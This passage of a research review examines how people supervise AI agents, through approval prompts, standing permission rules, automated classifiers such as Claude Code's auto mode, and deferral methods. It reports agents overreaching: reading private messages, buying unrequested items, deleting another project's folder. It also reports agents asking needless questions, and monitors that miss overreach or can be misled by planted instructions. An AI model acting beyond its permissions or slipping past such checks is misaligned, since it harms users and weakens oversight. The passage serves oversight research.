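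In the second study, people judged whether the agent's finished answers were right, using three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A cited summary linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap.

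Many people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable and they could imagine taking them themselves. The error was in how the agent had carried out one of the steps. A supervisor who reviews the email agent's plan to "find the client's address, write the summary, send it" could make the same mistake by trusting the sensible plan and not noticing that the address is wrong.

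For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record, so clicking a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
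| Average confidence when people missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people find more errors. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgments with the new display came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. They seem to have caught errors faster with the new display, but the study had so few people that the interval for the difference includes no effect. The evidence for the rise in confidence after a miss is somewhat stronger, and that rise is worrying because a confident person has less reason to check again.

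The green check marks beside the requirements may have caused some of this. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a check mark. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by having their monitor record what the agent did. Participants in this study could also use the web freely, and many repeated parts of the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that a hurried supervisor would get.

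Participants often checked the parts of the agent's work that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. The pilots in the simulator studies also tended to look where they expected to find confirmation.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Mistakes can also come from a website that misleads both the agent and the person watching it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data.

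The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator rather than live runs. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task, so their choices amounted to approving and terminating.

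Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. In Tang and colleagues' table, supervisors did better than people working alone in ten tasks and worse in two, and everyone in both groups avoided the manipulation in the other four. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that supervision helped in 14 tasks. Each group had about 11 people, so one person's choice changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

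This comparison gives supervision credit for the agent's own good choices. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five show better what the supervisor contributed:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings chosen by default | 33% | 80% |
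| Confusing wording on a consent box | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Needless account registration | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised or downplayed information | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. An agent that asks at the right moment therefore helps, but supervisors still went along with the manipulation nearly half the time. When faced with the needless registration, several people thought creating an account was normal.

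People often protected themselves by ending the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern, even if they hadn't recognized it. A supervisor who stopped every task would therefore have scored perfectly without completing a purchase. An instruction such as "Read the terms first, then continue" might have protected people while still allowing the purchase, but they were watching a recording and couldn't give the agent instructions.

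Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Four said they looked only at the item Operator had chosen. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and decided the bags might be too small. Thirteen had to guess why Operator made its choices, and eight kept switching between its written plan and the moving web page, which made them miss actions.

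Some participants were happy for the agent to fill in forms and search through settings, but wanted to choose the product themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices before the person confirms. This would draw attention to alternatives at the point where supervisors were overlooking them, but the study didn't test it.

### Reviewing the plan before the steps

A supervisor can avoid some mistakes by stepping in before the agent proposes an action for approval. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf, with 48 participants working in a live web environment. It defined each strategy by how it divides the work between person and agent and how closely the person stays involved.

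Chen and colleagues separately measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the person successfully intervened once the action was visible. Most studies combine these two steps. The choice of strategy affected the first more reliably than the second. With plan-based strategies, agents took problematic actions less often, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping those that remained.

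If agents take a problematic action in a share *o* of tasks and people correct a share *i* of those, the share of tasks left with an uncorrected problem is

harm = o × (1 − i)

In an invented example, 40 of 100 tasks go wrong without a plan review, and the supervisor rescues 30% of them, leaving 28 failures. If reviewing the plan halves the number that go wrong and the supervisor still rescues 30%, 14 failures remain. Without the review, the supervisor would have to rescue 65% of the 40 to get the same result. The experiments above suggest that raising the rescue rate that much is hard.

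Reviewing a plan probably helps partly because supervisors can catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. If the agent's plan includes "email the summary to everyone on the client's list", the supervisor can correct it in a few words. Supervisors also read one document instead of dozens of prompts. Anthropic's users seem to give plans more attention too, since they reject plans far more often than individual commands.

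People reviewing a plan can't see a misleading checkbox on a page that the agent hasn't opened yet. The problems that remain after a plan review may also be the least obvious ones, so people might catch a smaller share of them even if they were just as vigilant. A study by He and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Someone who helped write the plan may pay less attention to how the agent carries it out.

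In the study's qualitative results, people's interventions depended on which controls they had and on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgment. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. A company that chose an interface by asking users which they preferred could therefore miss its effect on problematic actions.

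### Joint planning and takeover

Researchers have also built systems that combine plan review with several ways to step in later. Magentic-UI lets a person edit the plan before the agent starts, send messages while it works, take over the browser and hand it back, and check a summary at the end. CowPilot prompts the person for help when a web agent gets stuck. Cocoa lets the person plan with the agent and shape the process as it runs.

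Before Magentic-UI acts, a component called the action guard decides whether to ask the person for approval. The developer marks each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling a page never does. For actions marked "sometimes", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

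The system offers many ways to intervene, but when the guard interrupts at the most consequential moments, the person can only approve or disapprove. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 people wanted to suggest an alternative at that point. Four also wanted to return to the step where an error had occurred, change it and let the agent continue from there.

According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, research on Magentic-UI, CowPilot and Cocoa found better performance with a person involved than with the agent alone. This supports keeping a person available, but it doesn't show how much the extra controls help beyond approving and denying actions. The person may have improved the results by taking over the browser and doing the difficult step themselves, or by answering a question with a fact the agent couldn't have found. Zhu and Cai warn against treating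 an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Some researchers replace the person in the test with a simulated user, usually a language model that answers the agent's questions. This is an inexpensive way to test whether an agent asks useful questions and uses the answers well. But a simulated user doesn't get bored and reads every message in full, so these tests can't show whether a real supervisor would notice a problem.

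The Collaborative Gym benchmark includes both real and simulated users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that working with an agent improved results for both. In the simulated version, communication problems increased the number of steps needed. With real users, communication errors occurred in 65% of cases. A correction in words therefore has a sizeable chance of going wrong, even if the overall work improves.

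In the first Magentic-UI study, 12 people ran three tasks at once, an arrangement designed to distract them. They could use all of the system's controls, which gave them a wide choice of interventions. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass.

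In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't residents of Washington State, who pay a different price. They asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

So a correction can fail even after the supervisor has noticed the problem and chosen a suitable option, if the agent doesn't carry it out and the person can't do the step themselves. In the decision model, this lowers *v*, the value of a correction. Agents have improved since these studies and may now follow such requests more reliably. That should make redirection more useful to people who notice a problem, but it should not increase how many people notice one.

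### Noticing a problem or lacking a way to fix it

If a lack of options were the main reason people miss an agent's mistakes, people with many options should catch most of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having 36 people who knew at least basic Python work with a coding agent on six tasks. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and ask for changes.

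The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed a visible test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some ran only general checks, some never tried an example that would have exposed the defect, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it. But they readily recognized a problem when the visible test failed.

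The options did help people who used them to investigate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they fixed it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% compared with 43%), which may mean they were reading and thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed.

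In these experiments, people were limited more by failing to recognize problems than by lacking options. Hossain and colleagues cut approvals of harmful requests by more than half without adding a button, while participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had nearly every button and still missed most of the hidden defects. In the decision model, better recognition also makes a redirect button more valuable. The button would gain 303 minutes per 1,000 proposals before costs at the detection rate for the consequence screen, compared with 54 at the rate in Anthropic's trial.

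There is still a case for adding options now. The people who wanted to suggest an alternative to Magentic-UI's proposals had already found something to object to, and those who stopped Operator lost the whole task over one step. Results from the plan-based strategies suggest that a chance to intervene earlier can prevent mistakes that people would fail to catch later. But none of these experiments measured the value of a redirect button, which would require giving two groups the same information but different response options. Chen and colleagues came closest, but their strategies differed in how the work was divided and how involved people were, so the results can't be attributed to any one control.

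When people intervene may matter as much as which options they have. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects that people fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could account for some of the increase. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern holds, supervisors are most likely to make good use of a redirect button just after the agent has visibly failed, and may stop being as alert after a single good result.

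## Experiments on rules that approve actions in advance

Standing rules let a supervisor who is tired of prompts answer some of them in advance. This works only if people can write rules that allow the right actions and the software matches actions to rules correctly.

### How a rule matches an action

A rule states a decision (usually "allow", "ask" or "never") and describes the actions it covers. The description can name a tool (email), an argument (one recipient), a consequence (sending information to outsiders) or a period (until Friday). Before a tool call runs, the harness compares it with the rules. If several match, the strictest usually applies, so "never" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". A call that matches no rule usually goes to the supervisor.

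Suppose the supervisor in the mailing-list example considers two rules. The broad rule allows every use of the email tool. The narrow rule allows an email only if the client contact is the sole recipient and the subject is "Project summary". The agent then proposes three emails:

| Proposed email | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summary to the contact | Runs | Runs |
| Summary to the whole mailing list | Runs | No match, so the supervisor decides |
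| Invoice to the contact, an hour later | Runs | No match, so the supervisor decides |

The broad rule lets the original mistake through without prompting the supervisor. The narrow rule stops it, but also interrupts the supervisor over a routine invoice. A rule that specified only the recipient would handle all three emails correctly, but it would also let the agent send that recipient another client's contract.

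The order in which software checks rules can change the result. Suppose a supervisor writes "ask before every email" and adds "allow email to our contact" as an exception. Claude Code checks "never" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and Anthropic notes that a more specific rule doesn't change this order, so the supervisor still gets a prompt for email to the contact. Docker's software for running agents puts "allow" before "ask", so the email goes out without a prompt, as the supervisor intended. But with Docker's order, an old, broad "allow" rule would also override a new "ask" rule.

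### Standing rules compared with case-by-case approval

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan tested whether people without software backgrounds can use such rules to control an agent. Each of the 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and evening errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

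One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group first wrote one rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

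| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but they blocked less overreach. The adjusted difference in blocking was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions.

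The main reason is that most rules left the decision to the person. The 35 people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the person, who approved 133.

If people in the rules group had approved those 199 prompts at the same rate as the group without rules, they would have approved about 80 instead of 133. The rules group would then have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than the group without rules. So protection fell because people approved more of the prompts they saw, and the few automatic approvals did little harm.

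Yan can't say why people approved more. Selection explains some of it, because people who had banned access to private information never saw those prompts, so more permissive people answered them. But selection can't explain why, in the rules group, 60% of all overreach ran, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already screened the action, and treated the prompt as a formality. Their earlier preferences were also weak protection. The rules group received 56 prompts for overreach of a kind they had said before the task should never happen, and approved 24.

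Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories for spending, sending and deleting each covered both necessary actions and overreach. Choosing "never" would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Every action in the private information category that day was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for it. If all 35 had chosen it, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach without losing any necessary actions, though they could not have known this when they wrote the rules.

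Even clear preferences often did not lead to firm rules. In 22 cases, a person had answered "allow" to both earlier examples in a category or "never" to both, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. The agent's call to the airport to confirm the flight went beyond the task, but 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it, as did everyone in the rules group who got the prompt. The gap remains when that call is excluded. People approved 61% of the other overreach prompts in the rules group and 32% in the group without rules.

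The rules might save more time over a longer period. Yan's figures imply that people spent about 31 seconds writing rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. If they kept the same rules for a second day, they would save about 45 seconds compared with approving every action. They would also let through about 1.4 more overreach actions, so the saving would be worthwhile only if each of those were less harmful than losing about 32 seconds, and reading someone's private messages is clearly worse than that.

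The study was not fully randomized, because after the initial random assignment Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone, raising it from 16 to 35. In the original randomized sample, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the effect. The setting is a bigger concern, because participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day in which nobody's money or messages were at risk, and people might guard their own bank records more carefully.

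Yan is the only author, and the study had no ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. Participants gave informed consent, and Yan registered the analysis in advance and prepared the anonymized records for release so other researchers can check the numbers. The groups differed in several ways, so the result applies to these four coarse rules taken together. Rules that named a recipient or an amount might have done better.

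Participants felt highly in control in all three groups, even though the rules group blocked the least overreach.

### Matching a rule to a consequence

The participants' rules worked exactly as written because Yan had assigned each action to a category by hand. A real system has to categorize actions itself. A rule against deleting things should cover a tool called "purge_archive" even though its name doesn't include "delete".

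Yan built such a system for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool can do. For comparison, three people separately labeled 120 tools, including many deliberately difficult ones. On the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the people's complete set of action labels for 69% and their main label for 90%.

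When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Asking the supervisor whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The improvement was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, so the model made most of its mistakes with confidence above it.

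Yan also had the model label 10 difficult tools 10 times each, and five received different action labels in different runs. A ban that covers a tool today might therefore miss it after the software labels it again. The tests used honest descriptions, but an attacker could write a misleading one.

In the mailing-list example, this method also can't distinguish an email to one contact from an email to 400 people. The model labels the email tool once, without examining individual calls, so both emails have the consequence "send". A consequence rule is easy to understand and covers tools the supervisor has never heard of, but the supervisor must add an argument rule to tell good emails from bad ones.

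### Automated review in place of the supervisor

A supervisor can leave most approvals to a second model instead of writing rules. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, after the trial with 1,053 testers.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's "never" and "ask" rules still apply before any automated review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software then allows tools that can only read or search, calls that match the user's narrow "allow" rules, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. It sets aside "allow" rules broad enough to let any code run, which many users have written, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

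Every other action goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to block it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information with more reasoning. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and sending information to a service the user never mentioned. It also checks whether the user authorized the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server.

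When the software denies an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, or ends the run if there is no user interface.

The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, even when the user asks for them. The main category is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic says that a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and that organizations can add their own bans.

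In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. At those rates, it would let through 8.5 of the 50 wrong proposals in the decision model and block about four of the 950 good ones. People using the most detailed approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues would let through 12 of the wrong proposals and refuse 135 of the good ones.

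The tests used very different actions, so they don't allow a fair comparison between the two. The 52 actions were also ones that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A classifier could make the same mistake with the mailing-list email by treating the user's instruction to "email the client" as permission to email everyone on the client's list. Without the results of earlier calls, it also can't check whether the agent took an address from the contract or made it up. A standing rule that names the contact would settle both questions.

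Users may also not know that a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automated review that users could neither see nor control. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, the agent still created an email draft without asking. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clearly marked setting for automated review that was off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

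### Reusing an approval within limits

People may find it easier to write a rule when they have a real action in front of them. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that turns an approval into a rule with limits. When the agent wants to email a sales brochure, the prompt offers several scopes, such as this file to this person, or any file in the sales folder to this person. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limits in four respects:

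- **Source**: where the data comes from.
- **Destination**: where the data goes.
- **Sensitivity**: whether the data is private, or derives from private data.
- **Effect**: whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something.

In ConLeash, an approval to read files in the sales folder doesn't cover deleting them or reading the home directory. ConLeash also tracks private data as it moves. If the agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as private. The supervisor can add bans in ordinary language, and no approval overrides them.

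Sixteen people used ConLeash for some tasks and ordinary prompts for others. They chose a limited "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited "always allow" for 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. ConLeash approved 41.9% of calls based on earlier decisions, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. These results show that people will accept limited rules, but they don't show that such rules let fewer harmful actions through.

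Yan's participants chose a firm rule only 19% of the time. They had to decide about everything an agent might spend or send before it had done anything, while ConLeash's users saw a particular file and recipient. This may explain the gap, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. For example, ConLeash's users were already familiar with AI agents. Still, Yan suggests a similar remedy. After a user repeatedly approves the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient alone.

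Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their count, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, an agent that had permission to work on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

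This comparison favors ConLeash, because the researchers defined a violation by the same limits that ConLeash checks. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. Even with no false alarms, catching them would mean 278 prompts in 1,435 calls, or about one in every five, which could bring back the fatigue that the rules were meant to prevent.

ConLeash depends on a language model to translate each call into the four limits, which took 4.7 seconds per call in the tests. It also cannot express "allow for today", so approvals have no expiry date. It failed to enforce three of the 48 bans that people wrote in its user study because wording such as "don't touch my photos" was too vague.

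Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, ask less of the supervisor. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and updates them as the agent learns more. Any call that matches no rule fails, and the agent receives the reason. Before an update takes effect, a logic program checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the new rules would allow. If the condition holds, the update only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. In the email example, the first rules might allow the agent only to read the client's contract. Adding permission to email the contact named there would need approval, while a later ban on attachments would not.

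On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of updates to the rules needed approval. Attackers succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even when the software automatically approved every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The supervisor's attention mattered much less here than it does with ordinary approval prompts, because the rules blocked most attacks.

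Those tests measured attacks by outsiders, so they don't show how well Progent prevents an agent's own misunderstandings. If the model that writes the rules also takes "the client" to mean the whole mailing list, the bad email will match a rule and go out. A supervisor who reviews the first set of rules might catch this, just as they might when reviewing a plan.

Software can also guess what a person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained an assistant to predict users' later permission decisions. This saves people from writing rules, but unlike an explicit limit, a prediction can misjudge what the person would decide. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, compared six permission assistants in three scenarios with simulated users, and none was best in all three. One assistant turned a single decision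 into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

People therefore need to be able to change their rules, but only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let them change or withdraw a permission. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the reviewers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder during a session. Overlapping rules make withdrawal harder. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that can limit an agent to one month of a calendar, and warns that deleting a permission may not end the access if another permission also covers it. Similarly, if a supervisor deleted the rule "allow email to our contact" but left the older rule "allow all email" in place, the agent could still email the contact.

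## Tests of agents that hand decisions back to people

A standing rule can make the harness stop and ask, but only in cases that somebody foresaw. In other cases, the agent has to recognize that a decision belongs to a person and ask its supervisor. Researchers have tested this kind of deferral many times. They have hardly tested the other kind, in which the supervisor passes the decision to someone better placed or leaves it until later.

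### What a passed-on decision needs

When an agent asks its supervisor a question, the run may continue a minute later, but the wait can be much longer if the supervisor has to pass the decision on. In the mailing-list example, suppose the supervisor has heard that the client's contact may have changed, and only the account manager knows for sure. The supervisor passes the question to the account manager, who is in meetings until four.

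The harness then has to save the proposed email and the agent's record so the run can resume from the same place. It also has to identify who must answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every such request name the person who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the available options, what is paused and which event will restart it. If nobody can name an owner, the request may never get an answer that anyone is accountable for.

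The request also needs a deadline and a default in case nobody answers. If the default is to send the email, silence counts as approval, as with a timed veto. Holding the draft and alerting the supervisor is safer, although it does harm if the client needs the summary for a meeting that evening. A late answer is also risky, so if the account manager says yes two days later, the harness should check that the text and recipients still match the request.

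*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that used the riskier kind of default. People had ten minutes per court case to check whether it met a list of legal requirements, and they could answer only "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each one. When time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This was harmless in a simulation, but a real court using that default would accept claims that nobody had checked.

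Handing a decision to someone else also adds to that person's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait and how often people escalate them, and pausing low-priority agents when reviewers have too much to do.

### When a question is worth the person's time

Learning to defer is a way of training a machine to choose between deciding for itself and handing a case to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, if every mistake counts equally, the machine should hand over a case when

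P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right on this case)

They also include a penalty for consulting the person. If c is that penalty divided by the penalty for a mistake, the machine should hand over the decision when P(person is right) − c is at least P(machine is right).

Suppose the email agent is 80% sure that "the client" means one particular contact. The supervisor would be right 95% of the time, and asking them takes 5 minutes of their time. The account manager would be right 99% of the time, but involving them takes 10 minutes in total. The table adds that time to the expected loss from a mistake.

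| Who decides | Expected cost if a mistake wastes 1 hour | Expected cost if a mistake wastes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Supervisor | 8 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Account manager | 10.6 minutes | 16 minutes |

For the one-hour mistake, c is 5/60, about 0.083, so the agent should ask the supervisor whenever it is less than about 87% sure. For the ten-hour mistake, the supervisor should pass the question on. The rule extends naturally to choosing among several people, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work on training machines to do this.

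The rule compares the machine with the person, so low confidence alone is not a reason to ask. An agent that is 60% sure should still act if the supervisor would only be guessing. Similarly, as noted earlier, an intervention won't necessarily help just because the risk of failure is high. Mozannar and Sontag also train the machine's answers and its hand-over rule together, so that the machine can specialize in cases where the expert is weak.

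They tested their method on sorting images, detecting offensive language and reading chest X-rays, where each decision is a single label. Supervising an agent is more complicated, partly because the supervisor's accuracy changes during the day. If it fell from 95% to 85%, asking about the one-hour mistake would lose 14 minutes, and the agent would do better to act alone. The formula would therefore tell an agent to stop asking once its questions had worn out the supervisor, but it would have been better to ask fewer questions from the start.

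### Robots that ask with a statistical guarantee

To apply this rule, an agent needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, but language models are often overconfident. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offers a solution for robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model list four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and records the model's confidence in each.

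The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because KnowNo first checks them against example situations with known right answers, a technique called conformal prediction. For each example, KnowNo computes one minus the model's confidence in the right option. With 99 examples and a target success rate of 85%, it takes the 85th smallest of these numbers. If that is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence score of at least 0.3. It acts if one option remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

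An email agent could work the same way. If its confidence was 0.55 for the contact and 0.35 for the project team, it would ask which recipient the supervisor meant. If the values were 0.80 and 0.15, it would send the email to the contact.

The right option is then kept in at least 85% of new cases on average, however poor the model's confidence scores are, but a poor model must ask for help more often to meet that target. In kitchen tasks with an 85% target, a robot using KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method that chose equally good plans asked in 81% of cases. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker language model, KnowNo asked in 86%. In a longer task of sorting toy food, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials.

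Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the person had been wrong in a tenth of the kitchen cases where the robot asked, the share of right plans could have fallen by nearly seven percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the plan, and the robot completed 76% of the tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds on average, not for each request, and assumes that new cases resemble the examples, so a robot could do much worse on an unfamiliar type of request.

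A 2026 successor, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy), distinguishes between a robot that doesn't know what the person wants and one that can't do it. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements and compares them with the instruction. If several results seem plausible, it asks a question. If none does, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

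When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of the steps. The rate was 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single step, which favors a method that asks questions, and they ran only 40 trials per method. Still, the distinction between answering a question and taking over is useful for software agents. A supervisor can answer when an agent doesn't know which contact they mean, but needs to take over when it can't log in to the email account.

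### Questions that nobody needed to answer

Agents can also ask for information they already have. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small language models a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. The model could act or ask one question. Each request appeared twice with identical wording, once with a workspace that contained a single match and once with an ambiguous workspace.

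Four of the five models asked needless questions on 82–93% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on roughly 28–37%. These rates don't describe agents in general, because the researchers needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. Only these five of the 13 models they considered qualified, and many of the others always asked or never did. All five are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

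A fixed rule, not a person, supervised these runs. The rule had access to the item each request referred to. It stepped in when the model asked needlessly or acted on an ambiguous request, and supplied the correct reply. To check the rule, an independent person judged 60 runs without seeing the right answers. Their agreement with the rule was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a second blind check, the same person estimated that one of the fixes described below had reduced the need to intervene by 81%, while applying the rule gave 87%. These checks show that the rule gives much the same results as a person judging such cases, but not whether a busy supervisor would have intervened.

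Telling a model not to ask unnecessary questions increased its interventions from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82 in three sets of 200 requests. Changing the model's internal activity just before it replied worked better. The researchers did this only when internal signals indicated that the model had recognized the request as clear but was about to ask anyway. Total failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16, and the model still asked nearly all the questions it needed to.

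Training on the rule's corrections had mixed results. A run counted as successful if it at least halved both the interventions and the simulated supervisor's workload, lost no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and left the model's general abilities nearly intact. Ordinary training, which adjusted every layer of the model, met these conditions in nine of ten runs on four of the models. On the fifth, Qwen, it failed in all three runs because the model no longer asked enough of the useful questions.

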